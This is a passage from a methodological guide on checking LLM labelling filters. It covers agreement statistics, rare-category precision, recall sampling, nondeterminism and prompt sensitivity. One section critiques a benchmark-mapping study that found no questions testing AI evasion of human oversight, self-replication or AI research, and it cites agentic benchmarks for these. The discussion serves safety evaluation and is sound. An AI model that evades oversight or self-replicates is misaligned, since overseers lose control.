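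The figures are consistent with 100 yes-no judgements in which two people agreed on 66 items and GPT-4o matched them on 56 of those. On the other 34, any answer had to match one person and not the other, which adds an average of 17 matches with each person and brings GPT-4o's average agreement to 73%. A model would have needed to match only 49 of the 66 agreed items, or about three in four, to equal the people's 66% agreement with each other. When people disagree a lot, a mediocre filter can therefore agree with them, on average, more often than they agree with each other.

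When people agree closely with each other, models still tend to agree with them less. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two people and a Portuguese-language model called Sabiá graded answers to Brazilian university entrance exams against yes-no criteria. This was grading rather than labelling, but agreement is calculated the same way. On 200 judgements, the people agreed with each other 94.5% of the time, for a kappa of 0.82. Sabiá agreed with them 89.5% and 87% of the time, for kappas of 0.69 and 0.64. The gap was 5 to 7.5 percentage points in raw agreement, but much larger in kappa, at 0.13 to 0.18. Most of Sabiá's errors were accepting answers that people rejected, and an agreement figure alone doesn't show the direction of errors.

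Agreement among models can't replace a comparison with people. In *How Do I ...?* (2026), 11 models and three human experts sorted questions that students had asked a chatbot. On the questions that both groups labelled, Fleiss' kappa was 0.53 among the models and 0.47 among the experts. Adding the experts' labels to the models' lowered agreement slightly, to 0.52. The differences are small, but they suggest that the models shared interpretations of the categories that the experts did not. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that agreement statistics detect random errors but not a bias that two judges share. For example, if every model wrongly counts defence as "cyber", the models will agree on the wrong label.

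*LearnOpt* (2026) measured agreement only between models, and its planned human gold set was never finished. Two small models labelled the same 74 exam questions with a kappa of 0.51. The paper suggests that this is probably a lower bound on how reliable its categories are, because one model used throughout would be more consistent. A single model probably would be more consistent, but it would not necessarily be more accurate.

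### How the gold set is made

The human labels also contain errors. At their consensus meeting, Zhou and colleagues found that raters had misread words (English was not everyone's main language), lacked the knowledge to judge the hardest items, and judged some everyday knowledge differently because of their backgrounds. In a few cases, raters couldn't explain their ratings afterwards, possibly because they had been tired. Careful discussion removes many such errors, but if one person labels each item once, there is no way to notice them.

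Experts can also use different thresholds. In the study of app reviews, two people judged whether categories were novel, and one said yes for 27% of them and the other for 11%. They agreed on 74%, but their kappa was only 0.19. More labelling would not help, because the two people have different ideas of what "novel" means. A filter that perfectly copied one of them would score poorly against the other's labels.

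Researchers often remove difficult items from the gold set, which raises the filter's score. For *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) needed thousands of short texts labelled for whether they expressed concepts such as ambition or envy. Four people labelled 397 texts for ambition and 500 for envy, and could mark a text as borderline. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.75 for both concepts. The researchers then kept only the texts with a secure majority, for instance where three people agreed, one dissented and nobody called the text borderline. The filter was 98% accurate on the 360 remaining texts for ambition and 93% accurate on the 471 for envy.

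The rule makes sense for building a set of reliable answers, but the filter later had to label borderline texts too. For ambition, it labelled 98% of 360 texts correctly, or 353. If it got none of the 37 removed texts right, its accuracy on all 397 would be 89%, and if it got half of them right, about 94%. For envy, the corresponding figures are 88% and about 91%. The exact figures are unknown because the removed texts have no agreed label. The researchers had also refined the prompt until it was more than 90% accurate on labelled texts of this kind, which tends to raise the score further.

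The same effect appears in other studies. In the app-review study, GPT-4o's kappa with each person is 0.46 overall and 0.69 on the 66 items where the two people agreed. Gilardi and colleagues likewise counted only texts on which two trained students had agreed. A filter's accuracy on undisputed items is useful, but researchers should report it with the share of items they removed and, if possible, the filter's labels for those items.

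Agreement also depends on how the people worked. For *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), two authors checked GPT-5.4-mini's classification of ideas from 150 papers, and the average kappas were 0.84, 0.81 and 0.93 for three kinds of output. These are among the highest figures in recent work. But the authors had used the same 150 papers to calibrate their categories, and they describe their check as an audit of the model's outputs. If they could see each label before judging it, they may have accepted labels they would not have chosen themselves. People who build a gold set should label the items before seeing the filter's answers.

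### When an item has no single right label

All these comparisons assume that every item has one correct label, even if it is hard to find. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many items have several correct labels. The paper, which later appeared at NeurIPS as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, concerns models that rate other models' outputs, but its argument also applies to labelling.

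Guerdan and colleagues distinguish three reasons why people's labels differ. People may interpret the item or the rubric differently, or they may be careless. They may also find two labels equally reasonable, but the form allows only one. The last case is a problem because a person and a model could have identical views of an item and still pick different labels.

Suppose a gold set has 100 questions. On 80 of them only one label is reasonable, and on the other 20 both "cyber" and "not cyber" are. When people must choose, they label all 20 "not cyber". Two filters then get these results:

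| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 80 clear questions | 76 | 70 |
| Label for the 20 open questions | "cyber" | "not cyber" |
| Agreement with the gold set | 76% | 90% |
| Share of labels that people consider reasonable | 96% | 90% |

The gold set favours filter B, which made 10 real mistakes, over filter A, which made four.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters using simulations and five models that rated online comments for toxicity. They report that picking a model by the usual method can result in one 34% worse than the best available. In that case, the model picked was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose decisions to allow or block comments matched people's 55% of the time, while another model's matched 84% of the time.

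That result depends on a guess. The dataset contains only forced choices, so the researchers had to estimate how often a person who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The 34% applies if the rate was 30%. If it was 20% or less, the usual method picked the best model. The study shows that the choice of method can matter a great deal, but not how often it does in practice.

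Guerdan and colleagues propose several remedies for items where more than one label is reasonable. The simplest is to add an option such as "maybe" and tell people to use it whenever both labels are reasonable. Another is to have people mark every label they consider reasonable, and to count the model's label as right if it is among them. Researchers can also collect labels from more people. In the simulations, a decision based on one person's rating differed from the whole population's decision on 30% of items, and going from one rating per item to three improved the choice of model more than any other change. With the extra option, one rating per item worked as well as three without it. If people were only allowed to pick a single label, they recommend comparing how people's labels and the model's labels are spread across the options, instead of comparing only the most common label.

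Researchers can also resolve an ambiguous benchmark item by changing the definition. They choose what "cyber" means for their purposes, so a rule for borderline cases, like the one for the network command, can leave an item with one right label. Rewriting a rubric can't settle whether a comment is toxic, because that depends on what people find offensive. If human labellers have an extra option for ambiguous items, those who choose it should say which part of the rubric is unclear so that the researcher can fix it. This option should be separate from the filter's "unclear" label.

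Some items will remain open to either label however long the rubric becomes. The researcher can keep these in the gold set with both labels marked as acceptable, and calculate the main result twice, once with all of them counted as "cyber" and once with none. If 12 of 300 gold items are open and the two results are similar, the disagreement doesn't matter to the result. Otherwise, readers need to see both results.

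## What goes wrong when a category is rare?

Even when every item has one clear label, a filter with low error rates can be wrong about most of the items it assigns to a category if few items belong there. Suppose the filter for attack questions now has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 98%. It labels 90 of the 100 attack questions "cyber", but it also gives that label to 2% of the other 9,900, or 198. Only 90 of the 288 questions it labels "cyber" are attack questions, a precision of 31%.

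For a category with prevalence *p*, a filter with recall *r* and specificity *s* has a precision of

*pr* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)].

Here is the same filter on 10,000 items, with categories of different sizes.

| Prevalence | Correctly marked | Wrongly marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |
| 10% | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 200 | 4% |

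Better recall would barely help, because even if the filter found all 100 attack questions, its precision would rise only to 34%. Reaching 90% precision would require a specificity of 99.9%, meaning the filter could wrongly mark no more than 10 of the 9,900 other questions.

### High precision on a balanced sample

Adding extra members of a rare category to a gold set makes the measured precision much too high. On a set of 100 attack questions and 100 others, the filter above would have a precision of 98%.

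Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*. They had language models decide which search results belonged in 23 medical reviews. The reviews had included only 271 of the 119,695 records, or 0.2%. On a small test set of 800 records, made up of those 271 and 23 rejected ones from each review, GPT-4o had a recall of 91% and a precision of 82%. On the full collection, its recall was still about 90%, but its precision was only 3.8%, or roughly 25 wrongly selected records for every correct one.

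The figure somewhat understates the model's performance. A record counted as correct only if it was in the finished review, and reviewers reject many papers only after reading the full text, which the model never saw. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. But the drop in precision from 82% to 3.8% comes mainly from the mix of records, and a better model would also lose precision on the full collection.

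A researcher can avoid the problem by measuring recall and specificity on a balanced set and putting them into the formula, but only if the set has a great many negative examples. If the filter wrongly marks 2 of 100 questions outside the category, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. In the running task, precision would be 79% at the lower rate and 11% at the higher one. The researcher can instead measure precision directly by reading the 288 marked questions.

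### A map of 194,955 questions

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, and an accompanying Code of Practice lists capabilities and propensities that may contribute to the risks. In 2025, researchers used Gemini-2.5-Flash to find out which of these capabilities and propensities are tested by six well-known benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions), BBQ (social bias), CommonsenseQA, BBH (tasks that were hard for earlier models), Humanity's Last Exam (questions written by experts) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

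The prompt contained one question with its answer, options, subject tag and any context. It listed 13 capabilities and nine propensities, most defined in a few words, such as "Offensive cyber operations, hacking, exploits" for offensive cyber capability. The model had to assign a label if the question tested the attribute directly, if a correct answer required it, or if the question's main concern related to it. The prompt also included three short examples, followed by an instruction to return only the labels, without reasoning.

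Like the first draft of the "cyber" definition, the third criterion wrongly includes questions that are merely about a subject. One of the prompt's examples assigns the bias label to a question about the effects of racial bias in hiring, which a biased model could answer perfectly.

Five experts labelled 597 questions for the gold set. Two or more people independently labelled about a fifth of them, and the experts settled disagreements by discussion. Gemini did better than GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. Its precision for capabilities was 0.78 and its recall was 0.76.

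The team then labelled all 194,955 questions. Its main finding was that none tested any of three capabilities central to scenarios in which people lose control of AI: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and AI research and development.

### Does the zero hold up?

We can't tell from the gold set, because the team sampled it by benchmark, with at least 30 questions from each, and not by category. The table shows how many questions in each category the gold set would contain on average if the filter's counts were right.

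| Capability | Questions labelled, of 194,955 | Expected in the gold set |
|---|---|---|
| Processing several kinds of media | 9,502 | 34 |
| Long-horizon planning | 851 | 6 |
| Offensive cyber | 31 | 0.1 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 | 0.05 |
| Evading oversight, self-replication, AI research | 0 | 0 |

The gold set therefore probably had no questions about weapons, and the kappa of 0.75 mostly describes the common categories. The filter's recall for the rare categories is unknown.

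The team argues that the zeros would hold even with a considerable error rate. This is true if recall for the three capabilities is close to the overall 76% and the errors are independent. Under those conditions, if the collection had 10 questions about evading oversight, the chance of missing them all would be less than one in a million. But errors that come from how a category is defined are not independent, because a filter with the wrong definition can miss every question in the category.

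One of the three definitions doesn't fully match the category reported in the results, "self-replicate/improve". The prompt called the category "Self-modification" and defined it as "Altering own code or behavior". A question about how a program could copy itself to another server doesn't clearly fit that definition, so the zero for self-replication is partly a result about a different category.

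The small counts could also be too high. If the filter wrongly gave the weapons label to one question in 10,000, it would produce about 19 false labels, more than the 17 it assigned. A person could check those 17 in a few minutes.

### Counts that depend on the benchmark

The larger counts have other problems. The label for processing several kinds of media makes up 81% of all capability labels, a figure the team calls highly misleading because most of the questions given this label are pure text that refers to something visual, such as a geometry problem that describes a diagram. At the filter's rates, this label would also account for about 34 of the gold set's 47 or so capability labels. If the reported precision of 0.78 pools all the capabilities, the experts must have given most of those questions the same label. Their agreement with the filter would then show that both applied the same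 loose definition.

Of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the filter gave 1,852 the label for a tendency to use capabilities destructively, 1,852 the label for hallucination and 1,855 the label for unreliable performance. These properties are unrelated, and a difficult question in mathematics or classics does not test for the first. The near-identical totals suggest that the same 1,850 or so questions received all three labels because of the benchmark they came from, not because of what they asked. The individual labels could confirm or refute this inference.

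The prompt may be the cause, because its context field could include notes from the question's writer. In the team's worked example, a puzzle about pushing a boulder, the note describes how an earlier AI model failed. Such notes might lead a filter to classify every question as a test of AI failure. However, the puzzle received only the planning label, so the filter didn't classify every question this way. Rerunning the 1,852 questions without the context would test this explanation.

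The suspicious labels affect one of the published conclusions. The team reports that benchmarks devote an average of 12.35% of their questions to destructive use, and praises Humanity's Last Exam as forward-looking for testing it. That average comes entirely from the 1,852 questions with suspicious labels. They make up 74% of Humanity's Last Exam, and averaging that share with zero for the other five benchmarks gives 12.35%.

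The mapping includes 115,700 questions under MMLU, but *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes a benchmark of 15,908, of which 14,079 form the test set. The other 99,800 or so almost certainly come from MMLU's auxiliary training set, a separate pool of questions for training models. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) uses 10,000 questions from this pool for training.

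If the training questions were included, about half of the 194,955 questions do not belong to any benchmark on which developers report scores. The gold set would have the same flaw, with only about 44 of its 317 MMLU questions coming from MMLU proper. The team wanted to measure what developers' published evidence covers, so the training questions should have been left out.

### Which conclusions survive

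Even so, these six benchmarks very likely provide almost no information about self-replication or evading oversight. The best evidence for this is their format, and the labels add little. Researchers test such abilities by giving a model tasks to carry out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, shows how two models performed on tasks relevant to autonomous replication, such as obtaining computing power. A multiple-choice question about biology or social bias cannot measure these abilities.

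The finding that BBQ mostly tests discriminatory bias is also safe to rely on, because its creators designed it for that. The team's exact counts for weapons and offensive cyber are not, and neither is its claim that 88.2% of the questions cover the risk of harmful manipulation. The team got that number by adding up the labels for hallucination, bias and three other attributes, which counts a question more than once if it has several of those labels. It also counted ordinary factual questions as tests of hallucination, since a wrong answer is a false statement.

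The claim that the field has no standardised way to detect these capabilities goes too far. The team chose six benchmarks that developers commonly report and acknowledges that others exist. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists several from 2025, including RepliBench, with 86 tasks on self-replication, and AgentMisalignment, which covers avoiding oversight. A milder version of the claim is reasonable, since the European Commission's Joint Research Centre also describes safety benchmarks for systemic risks as still in development.

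Nobody seems to have published a recheck of the labels. A later project, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), assigns existing safety benchmarks to the Code's four systemic risks. Starting from safety benchmarks avoids having to search 194,955 questions for a few relevant ones, but a benchmark can still contain items that don't fit its assigned risk.

### Sampling the marked and unmarked items

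A plain random sample would have been a poor way for the team to check its zeros, because the category is rare. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critique of claims about searches of legal documents, points out that a "margin of error of ±5% at a 95% confidence level" just means a random sample of 385. A sample of that size would include only about four attack questions.

It is better to sample the items that the filter marked separately from those it did not. The researcher multiplies the share of true members in each sample by the number of items it was drawn from, to estimate how many true members the filter found, *F*, and how many it missed, *M*. Recall is then *F* / (*F* + *M*). In the running task, people can read all 288 marked questions, so they know that *F* is 90 and only have to estimate *M*, from a sample of the 9,712 unmarked questions.

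A small sample of unmarked items can be very misleading. In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, Webber (2012) gives the example of a search that returns 1,000 relevant documents but misses 3,000 more among the 100,000 documents it doesn't return, so its true recall is 25%. If people read 100 of the documents it didn't return, there is about a 5% chance that they find nothing relevant and estimate recall at 100%. Webber notes that this gives people who evaluate their own searches a reason to read as few documents as possible.

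If none of *n* randomly chosen items belongs to the category, the *rule of three* gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 3/*n* for the share of items that do. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and drug regulators use it for side effects that never occurred in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. For 300 items, the upper limit is 1%. If 1% of the unmarked questions were attack questions, the chance of drawing 300 without one would be 0.99^300, or about 5%.

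So a researcher who reads 300 unmarked questions and finds no misses can rule out a miss rate much above 1%. But 1% of 9,712 is 97 questions, more than the 90 that the filter found.

| Unmarked questions read, no misses found | Misses that remain possible | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 291 | 24% |
| 300 | 97 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 29 | 76% |
| 3,000 | 10 | 90% |

These are upper limits, not estimates. The filter in the running task really missed only 10 questions, and a sample of 300 would contain none of them about 73% of the time. The same sample can't distinguish that filter from one that missed 90. (The rule is slightly too cautious in the last row, because 3,000 questions are a large part of the collection.)

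The same rule applies to the map of 194,955 questions. Even if the experts found no questions about evading oversight among the 597 in the gold set, and we treat that set as a random sample, up to about 0.5% of the map, or 980 questions, could still be about it. To lower that limit to 100, people would have to read about 5,800 questions and find none.

When the sample does contain misses, the researcher should report an interval for recall. The simplest formulas assume that errors are symmetrical, an assumption that fails for rare categories. In one legal search task that Webber reanalysed, the usual method put recall between 49% and 107%. He recommends working out which numbers of found and missed documents are plausible given the two samples, then drawing many pairs of these numbers at random and calculating recall for each pair. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of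 the results. For the same task, this method gave 45% to 93%. In simulations modelled on legal searches, his intervals contained the true recall 95% of the time, compared with 86% for the usual ones.

Webber also tested how to divide the reading between marked and unmarked items. A split of about 20% marked and 80% unmarked gave nearly the narrowest intervals for recall in a range of cases, but it included too few marked items to estimate precision well. A researcher whose filter marks only a few hundred items can read all of them and use the remaining time for unmarked ones.

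Some unmarked items are more likely than others to be misses, so the researcher can divide them further. Suppose 700 of the 9,712 come from security benchmarks or contain security terms. People read 350 of these and find four attack questions. They also read 300 of the other 9,012 and find one. The estimated number of misses is 700 × 4/350 + 9,012 × 1/300, or 8 + 30 = 38, which puts recall at 70%. A single question accounts for 30 of those 38 estimated misses, so the interval around the estimate will be wide. Treating all 650 as one random sample would be worse, because it would give an estimate of 75 misses.

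### Keyword searches and cheap first passes

Many researchers narrow down a large collection before running an expensive filter. Suppose a keyword search keeps 1,500 of the 10,000 questions, including 70 of the 100 attack questions. The filter then finds 90% of those 70, or 63. Anyone who measures recall only among the 1,500 will report 90%, but recall over the whole collection is 63%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* stresses this point for legal searches, where recall always refers to the entire collection, whatever the search method.

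Narrowing the collection with a keyword search makes the category less rare, but it may not improve the filter's precision. If the filter still wrongly marks 2% of the other questions, it marks 29 of the remaining 1,430, and its precision rises from 31% to 68%. But its mistakes are probably not spread evenly. Most of the 198 questions it wrongly marked in the full collection are probably about defence and contain the same keywords as attack questions. If 150 of them pass the search, precision is 63 / 213, or 30%, and the researcher has lost 27 attack questions without improving precision. Keywords are more useful after the filter has run, for finding attack questions it missed.

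It is usually safer to make the first pass with a small language model and a broad question, such as whether an item could have anything to do with computer security, because this doesn't depend on particular words. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* found that small models could reach perfect recall on the medical reviews it examined, though they kept many irrelevant papers. If the first pass keeps 98 of the attack questions and 20% of the rest, the stronger model has to label 2,078 questions instead of 10,000.

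The prompt for a first pass should differ from the final rubric. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* found that prompts with detailed instructions and explicit criteria consistently had lower recall, and suggests that shorter, more general prompts may suit a first pass. Sanghera and colleagues also varied how strongly their prompts favoured inclusion. When the prompt strongly favoured it, GPT-3.5 kept every relevant record in the small set but rejected only 39% of the irrelevant ones. They also counted a record as included whenever a model repeatedly failed to return a usable answer. That is the right default for a first pass, because the next stage can remove a wrongly kept item but can't recover a dropped one.

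Keeping a label only when two filters both accept it removes more wrong labels, but it also loses any true label that either filter rejects. Sanghera and colleagues tested many pairs of models and people, some of which required both to accept a record and others only one. In the small set, 66 pairs kept every relevant record, and the best of these had a precision of 46%. On the full collection, the highest precision fell to 15%, though the pairs still reduced the amount people had to read by 38% to 99%.

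### Planting known questions

True members are so rare among the unmarked items that a random sample must be large to find enough of them. A researcher can get round this by adding known members. People write or collect, say, 50 attack questions that are not in the collection, mix them in and run the filter as usual. If the filter marks 45 of them, its recall on such questions is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 78% to 97%. The researcher removes the planted questions before counting anything else.

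Planting questions only measures recall on questions like the planted ones. People asked to write attack questions tend to write obvious ones, but the real questions a filter misses are often odd, such as a networking question with no mention of its use in an attack. The planted set should therefore come from several writers, include borderline cases, and match the formats of the benchmarks being searched. The writers should not have seen which items the filter tends to get right. Even if the filter then does well, someone still needs to read unmarked items.

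Planting known examples is most useful when a filter finds nothing. Before reporting that no benchmark question tests the ability to evade oversight, the team could have added 20 questions that do. If the filter had marked none of them, its failure to find real ones would not have been evidence that there were none. If it had marked 19, it would probably have marked any real ones too.

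## Does the filter give the same label twice, and does voting help?

The checks so far use one label per question, from a single run of the filter. Some labels would change if the researcher ran the same filter again, and more would change if somebody reworded the prompt or the provider replaced the model. A label that depends on the run, the wording or the model version is weak evidence about the question itself.

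### Identical requests can get different answers

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a setting called *temperature* controls how randomly the software chooses among them. At temperature 1, the software draws tokens according to their probabilities. If a model gives "cyber" a probability of 70% and "not cyber" 30%, two runs will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the answer should never change.

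In practice, a model's output can vary even at temperature zero. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, researchers asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

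The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if we add from left to right, because each 4 is rounded away. If we add the two 4s first, we get 1,010. A provider processes many users' requests together as a group. The size of the group depends on how busy the servers are, and it changes the order of the additions inside the model. (This grouping is separate from putting several items in one prompt.) Thinking Machines rewrote the routines so that the order no longer depended on the size of the group, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. In a speed test, the fix raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. Only people who run the model themselves can apply it.

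Different hardware has a similar effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size at temperature zero. According to a summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), accuracy on a set of competition maths problems varied by up to 9%, and the outputs of models that reason at length diverged within about 100 tokens on nearly every problem.

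A filter that returns one word has fewer chances to vary between runs than one that first reasons for hundreds of tokens. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities in four small models. The probabilities varied between runs mainly when they were between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less near 0 or 1. At temperature zero, rounding can change a one-word label only if the two options are almost equally probable, so the labels that change probably belong to borderline questions.

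Repeated runs at temperature zero also miss most of the borderline questions, because a model with only a 55% preference for "cyber" still gives that label nearly every time. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) used temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 for this reason. *LLM4Trust* (2026) found that lower temperatures made outputs more consistent but not clearly more accurate. A sensible compromise is to measure consistency at a higher temperature and produce the final labels at zero.

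### Changes to the prompt have larger effects

The best side-by-side measurements of these effects come from *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026). Seven models labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, using the same definitions in 12 versions of the task. The two questions appeared together, in either order, or separately. Each prompt contained one tweet or six, with or without a request for a confidence score. Each model labelled every tweet three times per version, at temperature 1.

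Between identical runs, the median kappa was 0.91, although the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, fell as low as 0.19 in one version of the task. Between versions, the median was 0.76. On average, batching six tweets in one prompt lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points. Asking for a confidence score raised it by 2.3 points, so the request changed the labels being scored. These averages are little help in correcting a particular filter, because batching raised the share labelled hate speech in three models and lowered it in four.

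Reiter and colleagues also calculated how the margin of error around the share of offensive tweets grows as each source of variation is added. Squaring the margins gives each source's approximate share of the total variance.

| Source of variation | Margin of error once included (95%) | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Which tweets were sampled | ±1.5 points | 1% |
| Repeated runs | ±1.6 points | under 1% |
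| Version of the task | ±11.1 points | 74% |
| Choice of model | ±12.8 points | 25% |

A researcher who reported only the sampling error would understate the uncertainty by a factor of more than eight, and running the same prompt again would not reveal the problem. These figures are probably higher than a well-built filter would produce, because they include weak models that a check against a gold set would have ruled out, and because hate speech is hard to define. Human labels also depend on how the task is presented, but less so. Across five versions of the task for human labellers, the standard deviation of the share was about 3 percentage points, compared with 5.6 to 5.7 for the models.

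Rewording the prompt alone can change many of the labels. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 prompts that all asked which of six kinds of answer a question calls for. At temperature zero, GPT-4o mini was right on 80.8% of 500 questions with the best prompt and 54.6% with the worst, so at least 26% of the labels changed between the two. The best prompt began "Examine the meaning of the question", and the worst began "If someone asks the following question". A full rubric would probably narrow the gap, since both prompts listed the six category names without defining them. Labels were more stable on a second task, rating the truth of political claims.

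The order of the prompt's parts matters too. Reversing the order of a codebook's categories changed labels in Halterman and Keith's behavioural tests. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that reordering the labelled examples can by itself change how models rank on a benchmark.

Direct measurements of how a provider's silent model update changes labels are hard to find, but switching between two named models shows how large a change could be. On the same tweets, GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8% as hate speech on average and GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6%. An update within one model version should change much less, but nobody outside the provider can check. Researchers should request a dated version where the provider offers one, and save every raw output. *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (2026) had to regenerate more than 53,000 missing outputs and, although the same model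 version was still available, calls the new outputs replications rather than recoveries of the originals.

A small control set can reveal an update to the model. Suppose a researcher runs the same 200 questions through the filter every week, and normally about four labels change. If 14 change one week, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the researcher should not mix labels from before and after that week.

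### Measures of consistency

The simplest measure is the *flip rate*, the share of items that do not get the same label in every run. *LLM4Trust* calls it the inconsistency rate and uses five runs. A flip rate has to be reported with the number of runs, because it rises as runs are added. If every item has a 10% chance of getting its less common label in each run, 18% of items will flip in two runs and 41% in five.

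The *consistency score* is the share of an item's labels that match its most frequent label, averaged over items. It tends to look high even when labels vary, because with two categories and seven runs it can't fall below 4/7, or 57%. A score of 0.989 over seven runs could mean that about 8% of items had one dissenting label.

Both measures have the same problem with rare categories as raw agreement between people. Suppose one run of the "cyber" filter marks 288 of 10,000 questions, a second marks 280, and 250 are marked in both. Only 68 labels changed, or 0.7%, but those 68 are 21% of the 318 questions that either run marked. Kappa between the runs is 0.88, which is a fairer measure of their agreement.

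To measure how consistent labels are across prompts, Liu uses the *pairwise agreement rate*, the share of items to which two prompts give the same label. With 20 prompts, there are 190 pairs. The average rate across pairs shows how stable the labels are, and the standard deviation shows whether a few unusual prompts cause most of the disagreement.

A breakdown of variance attributes the differences between labels to the items, prompts, models and runs. Ideally, nearly all the variance would come from the items. In the tweet study, the content of the tweets accounted for 59% of the variance in labels for offensive language and 56% for hate speech. The breakdown requires at least two runs of each prompt on each item. With only one run, as Stanford AIMS Lab points out for evaluations in general, we can't tell whether a combination of prompt and item gave an odd result by chance or would do so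 every time.

### Nine narrow categories and three broad ones

Yamasaki, Sugahara and colleagues (2025) found in *Function-based Labels for Complementary Recommendation* that labels were slightly more consistent when models had more categories to choose from, even though more categories give a model more ways to contradict itself. They had two models label pairs of household and office products. One prompt offered three familiar categories: complementary, substitute and unrelated. The other offered nine defined by what the products do, such as "Item A can be replenished with item B". They ran each prompt seven times per pair and merged the nine categories back into three for the evaluation.

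| | Three categories | Nine categories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, consistency score | 0.942 | 0.954 |
| GPT-4o-mini, consistency score | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, F1 against people | 0.703 | 0.822 |
| GPT-4o-mini, F1 against people | 0.729 | 0.849 |

The gain in consistency is tiny for GPT-4o-mini, and its score for complementary products fell from 0.995 to 0.985. If the merging came before the consistency score, switches between two kinds of complementary product didn't count as changes either. The gain in accuracy is much larger. It probably comes from the definitions rather than the number of categories, because "can be replenished with" is less open to interpretation than "complementary". GPT-4o-mini's labels were already almost perfectly consistent with the three vague categories, but they reflected an interpretation that people didn't share.

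Extra categories without this advantage can reduce accuracy. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026), a model graded school science answers on scales with two, three or five categories. Its accuracy fell from 76% with two categories to 57% with five, but mistaking one fine category for another counted as an error. The "cyber" filter may work better if the model chooses between narrow categories, such as "finding weaknesses", "getting in" and "repairing weaknesses", and a program then combines them.

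### A protocol for the "cyber" filter

The researcher doesn't need to run every test on all 10,000 questions, because most of them are about chess or chemistry and will never be labelled "cyber". It's better to use a sample of 400, with 150 of the 288 marked questions, 150 of the 700 unmarked ones that come from security benchmarks or contain security terms, and 100 of the rest.

1. Run the finished prompt five times on these 400 questions, at the provider's default temperature.
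2. Have several people reword the prompt without changing any condition, and run five such versions twice each.
3. Reverse the "include" and "exclude" lists, and separately the labelled examples, and run each version twice.
4. Run the original prompt twice on the model that would replace the current one.

This takes 21 runs, or 8,400 calls, which is fewer than it takes to label the collection once. Suppose none of the 100 other questions changes, and the other two groups give these average results per run.

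| What changed | Marked questions that lost the label (of 150) | Security questions that gained it (of 150) | Estimated labels changed in the collection | Estimated number marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 2 | 15 | 292 |
| Wording | 12 | 9 | 65 | 307 |
| Order of the lists | 8 | 3 | 29 | 287 |
| Model | 45 | 6 | 114 | 230 |

The estimates scale each group up to its real size, so 12 of 150 marked questions stand for 23 of 288. Reversing the lists hardly affects the total but changes 29 labels, about twice as many as repeating the run unchanged, so a stable total doesn't show that the labels are stable. The estimates also assume that no labels change among the remaining 9,012 questions, which a sample of 100 can't establish. Running the whole collection a second time would show whether any of those labels change by chance.

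The researcher should then read the questions whose labels changed when the wording changed. If many of them are about password-cracking tools, for example, the rubric is unclear about whether those belong, and adding a rule will help more than further runs. The researcher has to stop tuning before looking at the results of the wider study, or they will be tempted to pick the wording that gives the answer they prefer.

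### When voting helps

Many researchers run a filter several times and keep the most frequent label. The usual argument assumes that errors are independent. If each run is right 90% of the time, the chance that at least three of five are right is

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 99.1%.

Suppose instead that the filter always gets the same 10% of items wrong, for instance because it counts every defence question as "cyber". Each run is still right 90% of the time, but all five runs make the same mistakes, so the filter is perfectly self-consistent and the vote is also right only 90% of the time.

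| Errors | One run is right | Vote of five is right | Two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 99.1% | 82% |
| 8% of items always wrong, the rest of the errors random | 90% | 92% | 96% |
| The same 10% always wrong | 90% | 90% | 100% |

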